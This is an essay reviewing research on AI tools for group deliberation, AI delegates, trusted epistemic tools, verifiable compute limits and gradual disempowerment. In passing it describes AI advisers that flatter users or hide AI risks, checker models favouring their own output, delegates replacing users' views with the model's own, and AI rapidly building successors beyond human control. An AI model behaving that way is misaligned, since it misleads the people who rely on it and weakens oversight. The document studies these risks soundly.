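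*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people helped to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time for five minutes. One experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. In the other, each of 225 groups had three conditions in random order: a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that looked for problems such as premature agreement, and no facilitator. AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement in either experiment. There was little room for an increase, since the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first-round discussion.

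The facilitators did affect where the money went. The share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower in groups with the problem-spotting facilitator than in unassisted groups, and 3.8 points lower in groups with the summarising facilitator. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals from participants, which made those proposals seem more legitimate or turned them into reference points. The analysis shows how a facilitator can influence a decision without arguing for anything, but it was exploratory and can't show which division of the money was better.

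Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. But they took turns no more equally than before, and they sent slightly fewer messages, about 14 per discussion instead of 15. A city that judged such a tool by a satisfaction survey would miss both the unequal participation and the change in the decision. The results may not generalize well to longer deliberations on more divisive questions.

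Deliberation is also part of Safeguarded AI, because a proof can show that a system meets a safety specification but doesn't determine how much risk people should accept. In October 2024, when Ammann was a Technical Specialist on the programme, ARIA offered £3.4 million for social, legal and economic research that included ways for the public to deliberate on specifications and acceptable risks. The solutions didn't have to use AI. One topic was "societal risk curves", which nuclear and aviation regulators use to relate the number of deaths in an accident to how often such accidents occur. The public might decide, for example, to tolerate an accident that kills ten people once every 1,000 years, but one that kills 100 people only once every 100,000 years. ARIA later funded six teams, whose work includes deliberation procedures.

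In a 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann keeps this aim and connects it to gradual disempowerment, asking whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through which people keep them broadly aligned with human interests. Better deliberation might not be enough for that. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even direct democracy would necessarily serve citizens better in the long run, because a state that follows public opinion more closely is also more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

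### AI delegates

People don't have time to take part in every decision that affects them. An *AI delegate* is an AI system that represents a person's interests in negotiation or collective decisions. Kulveit and colleagues want delegates that can represent people faithfully and keep pace with the competition that is displacing people.

Low, Duys and colleagues built a public platform to try this out (*Habermolt*, 2026). Each agent interviews its user and writes a profile from what it learns. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user sets, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Agents can also propose statements for the whole group, and every agent ranks the proposals. A voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons picks the winner. Users can edit their agent's profile, opinions and rankings at any time, and the platform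 recalculates the result.

The main problem is that agents working alone tend to sound alike. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions written from stored profiles scored 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working alone began with the same phrase. Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive, and agents hosted outside the platform, probably running on a wider range of models, had the same problem. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users chose whether to be interviewed. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own views are replacing those of the users.

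Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, scoring each for how well it represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. No method did best on both. Their existing voting system scored as the most representative, but its statements were vague. A model told to be specific wrote the statements that were easiest to act on, but the two AI judges disagreed about how representative these were. One judge preferred them to a basic AI-written statement in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87%. Neither figure measures whether the human users would have recognised the statements as their own.

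Users could correct their delegates, but of the 91 people whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The platform emails users each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them, but they have to read the email and respond. Correcting the profile affects only future opinions, so users must find and fix earlier ones individually. This takes longer the more a delegate has done, and people use delegates because they are short of time.

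## Whether better reasoning would make the AI transition safer

In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* (July 2025), Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Ammann, starts from the premise that almost nobody wants the world to end. If people cause a catastrophe, he argues, it will be because they misunderstood their situation, failed to act together or couldn't steer their institutions. He proposes a threshold of competence in these three areas, perhaps a high one, beyond which a society could largely stop endangering its own survival. Advancing AI adds to the dangers, but it could also help society reach that threshold. Douglas thinks reaching it might deserve a higher priority than aligning AI models, because a competent enough society could put off the alignment problem for as long as it needed to.

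A commenter doubted that any such threshold exists, because no society finishes improving its reasoning. Douglas agreed, and restated the goal as a tipping point past which people can keep solving new problems as they come up. This claim is easier to believe but weaker, because a society past the tipping point still has to solve each problem before that problem does irreparable harm.

Even the modest version requires more than a working tool. People have to use the tool, trust it for good reasons, coordinate on what it shows them, and have enough power to act.

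### Getting people to use the tools

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden in April 2026, predicts that adoption will become one of the hardest parts of AI for epistemics. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was the quality of AI models. By 2026, existing models could already support many useful tools that nobody had made the effort to build. As AI automates software development, anyone with a large computing budget will be able to build strong tools quickly, but building them won't ensure that people use them.

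The internet is a discouraging precedent. A commenter on Douglas's essay wrote that, in 1980, they would have expected the internet to improve coordination and decisions more than the chatbots of 2025 would, but it made some things better and others worse. Douglas expects today's models to do the same by default, but sees some advantages this time. The head of an AI company has more reason to worry about extinction than the head of a social media company. A few companies control most of the technology, which may make it easier to steer. Much of the benefit could also come from helping a small number of powerful people understand their situation and cooperate. Tools that everyone needs could run on existing models, while uses that might need stronger models, such as international negotiation and oversight of AI companies, involve few people.

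This makes the task smaller, but it depends on the people with the most power wanting the tools. Douglas lists international coordination and democratic oversight among the cases where adoption could be very difficult. Some leaders might also want to keep the tools to themselves. Forethought worries that whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political power, and use that to stay ahead. A good forecast is as useful to someone planning to seize power as to someone trying to prevent it, so uneven adoption could make Ammann's "unilateral domination" more likely.

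### Trusting the right ones

Forecasting tools can earn trust in public because anyone can compare their predictions with what happened. Other tools can't be checked this way. If a city council asks an AI system how much the taxpayers on the hill owe to the residents of the flood plain, no later event will show whether the answer was right. If developers train the system on answers that people found helpful, it may become merely persuasive. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for cases like this, in which a powerful tool leads people away from the truth and nobody can tell. This can happen even if the tool has no tendency to seek power.

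Developers could ask other AI systems to check the answers, but those systems would need checking too. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. A checker with this bias could approve mistakes that it would have made itself.

Forethought's other main worry is "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and then can't easily leave. Someone might deliberately build a propaganda tool that looks neutral, but Forethought thinks a mediocre early product is more likely. Such a product could gain users before anything better exists, then recommend itself and disparage its rivals for commercial reasons. The risk is especially high for tools that judge misinformation. Building a good one currently takes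 editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can do that work, the main requirement will be computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy.

Early mistakes also tend to compound. People who reason well are better at choosing their next source of information, while people with distorted information may reject sources that would correct it. Cults exploit this by persuading members to cut off sceptical relatives.

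Forethought's main remedy is to make tools open to inspection, so that people who disagree about which to trust can examine how each one works and how it has behaved. Organisations that can't afford to build the best tools could still test them and publish the results, which would give larger companies a reason to behave well. Forethought also argues that careful developers shouldn't hold back for fear of causing lock-in, because some other tool would take the lead instead. These are good answers for forecasting, where auditors have something to measure, but much weaker ones for moral and conceptual questions, where Forethought admits it has no clear picture of a solution.

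### Acting together on a warning

If people do trust good AI advisers, they could coordinate around their advice. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* applies this to a scenario in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors and people lose control. Advisers with sound judgement would notice the danger and warn against it. But developers might train them to keep quiet about the risks of AI development, or the advisers might tell users what they want to hear. Different groups could also listen to different advisers, so some might slow down while others race ahead.

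The essay compares this last problem to a stag hunt turning into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, everyone does best by cooperating, provided that the others cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting whatever the others do. Some invented payoffs for an AI company deciding whether to pause show the difference:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
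| Company races and believes the warning | 3 | 2 |
| Company races and dismisses the warning | 5 | 2 |

If both companies believe the warning, they are in a stag hunt. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better if p is above two-thirds. A company that dismisses the warning expects 5 from racing while its rival pauses, so it races whatever its rival does. The rival can predict this and does better by racing too, even if it believes the warning, because it gets 2 instead of 0.

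Agreement about the danger is therefore valuable because it turns the 5 into a 3. The essay expresses hope that better scientific institutions and structured debate could bring people who rely on different models closer together. A commenter on Douglas's essay imagined a worse outcome, in which a few factions are each peaceful and well coordinated internally, but almost all of them are wrong about something crucial and they are in bitter conflict with one another.

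A company might accept that racing is dangerous but still expect a payoff of 5, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the risk. Better reasoning wouldn't stop it from racing. Douglas concedes that some disagreements are about values, since some people would knowingly gamble on advanced AI in the hope that medical breakthroughs would save their families.

### Facts that rivals can verify

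Even two companies that believe the warning have to be fairly sure of each other, and neither has much reason to take the other's word. Ammann's work on verification addresses this kind of problem. In the Institute for Progress report of August 2025, Ammann and David Dalrymple compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because only sellers knew how worn a car was. Similarly, AI developers can't prove much about a model without giving outsiders full access to it.

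Ammann and Dalrymple propose attaching a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes the secrets stored there and disables the chip if it detects tampering. The processor would connect to the path that carries the AI chip's data, so outsiders wouldn't have to trust the rest of the machine. Using a private key that nobody could copy, it could produce a cryptographic proof that a model had passed a particular safety test, or that a training run had stayed within a limit. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model or its training data. Software alone can produce similar proofs, but for AI this still takes far too much computation.

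Suppose two rivals agree not to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach this limit in about 58 days. If every chip had a guarantee processor, each side could prove it had stopped in time without giving the other's inspectors access to its models.

The proof would cover only what the processors measured, so it would miss chips without them, though separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers might reveal some of those chips. Training compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and passing a safety test means little if the test is poor. Both sides would have to trust the hardware too. Ammann and Dalrymple want engineers to develop it in the open so independent experts can search for hidden weaknesses. They also want its rules to be updatable, which is useful but gives a lot of power to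 whoever controls the updates.

None of this exists at scale. Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could take the technology far enough for industry to complete it. They don't expect companies to develop it in time on their own, and data centres are meanwhile filling with chips that lack it.

Their case is mostly about markets and policy. Customers could trust what they buy, and governments could allow wider exports of AI chips while limiting their misuse. Ammann makes the link to collective reasoning in her January 2026 essay, where she writes that "trust infrastructure grounds information infrastructure". Secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors give people facts they can rely on, which help them work out what they want and reach agreements they can enforce. The example of two rivals with a training limit illustrates this idea but is not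 Ammann's own.

Verification might also help with a weakness in Ammann's argument. She hopes that defence will prove easier than attack, and writes that otherwise "there may not be much anyone can do". A commenter, drawing on Eric Drexler's work, replied that countries often can't tell one another's defensive preparations from offensive ones. If a country could prove that it was building only defences, others would have less reason to feel threatened. The country could then build enough defences to be safe, even if defence cost considerably more than attack. Where attack is so cheap that no defence would work, countries would need to agree on restraint instead.

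People will still make mistakes that better information could have prevented. Ammann's answer is resilience, which her MATS profile lists as her field alongside AI assurance. Her Foresight Institute talk on resilience covered learning from harmful events as well as preventing them. A city with evacuation plans and a second line of flood defences can survive a bad forecast and make a better one next time. Better reasoning should help people learn from harmful events, though Ammann doesn't make that connection in the talk's abstract. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case because it might never produce a disaster to learn from.

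### Understanding without leverage

The most serious objection to relying on better reasoning is that people may understand their situation and still be unable to change it. Much of this objection comes from the paper Ammann co-wrote. Suppose the tools work and people trust the right ones. The city's residents can see that AI systems write the city's plans and most of its news, and that taxes on AI companies pay for its services. Nearly all of them want more influence, but they may not get it because the council no longer needs their work, taxes or cooperation.

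Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI's influence. Regulators could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict the assets that AI systems may own. Governments could tax AI revenues and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But such limits usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the more they gain by evading the limits. Suppose a law requires a council official to approve every housing decision an AI system makes. An official with 400 decisions to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the council can obey the law with very little oversight. Countries that adopt strict limits could also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, though they think the measures could give people time to develop something better.

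The best reply is that people should use their leverage while they still have it. Voters and workers can still impose limits, and tools that reveal the danger sooner would give them more time to do so. Douglas thinks existing models could do much more for collective reasoning than people ask of them, though he accepts that his plan fails if AI advances very fast. Ammann adds that good values could be a competitive advantage, because honesty and integrity make agreements easier to keep. Groups that have these values may therefore cooperate better and outcompete others. If so, people wouldn't have to hold back competition forever to keep their influence.

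But people need something to bargain with. Ammann acknowledges that trade tends to favour those who start with more, and offers an example in which this might be acceptable. Alice starts with 2 resources, Bob starts with 1, and both double their holdings every year. Bob always has half as much as Alice, but he is only ever a year behind her.

The example depends on Bob starting with something and his holdings growing as fast as Alice's. If he starts with nothing because his labour has lost its value, doubling leaves him with nothing. If Alice's holdings triple each year while Bob's double, she has about 115 times as much as he does after ten years. He is richer than before, but she can outbid him for anything scarce, such as land or political influence. This second case is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people prosper while losing their share of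 control. Bob could still have very little say even if a bargaining tool found him every deal worth making.

Douglas seems to recognise the problem. He told a commenter that the best version of his plan might have to give people direct influence and power, not just help them reason and coordinate, but that he was confused about how important this was. Forethought, writing about a world with better reasoning, concedes that the challenges "might still prove insurmountable", but says people would at least fail because the problem was too hard and not through avoidable mistakes.

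More democracy is one obvious way to give people power. Kulveit and colleagues have doubts about direct democracy, but their more basic concern is that people are used to thinking on a small scale, and that it isn't clear what it would mean for a vast system of institutions and AI models to serve people's interests.

In response, they call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a whole society of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. The US Federal Reserve shows why aligning each model separately might not be enough. A commenter on Douglas's essay observed that it can pursue a goal as broad as "maximum employment and stable prices" within legal and ethical bounds. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions stay connected to human interests largely because they are run by people, who can use their judgement or refuse an order.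 If AI systems replaced the staff, the bank could lose this protection even if each system faithfully did its assigned job.

Researchers in ecosystem alignment would try to work out what could take its place. Kulveit and colleagues suggest drawing on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science, but don't yet offer a method. They say the field also lacks a compelling picture of success, in which people still have meaningful influence in a society that includes very capable AI. Ammann tries to supply one in her January 2026 essay, though she says it isn't a full plan.
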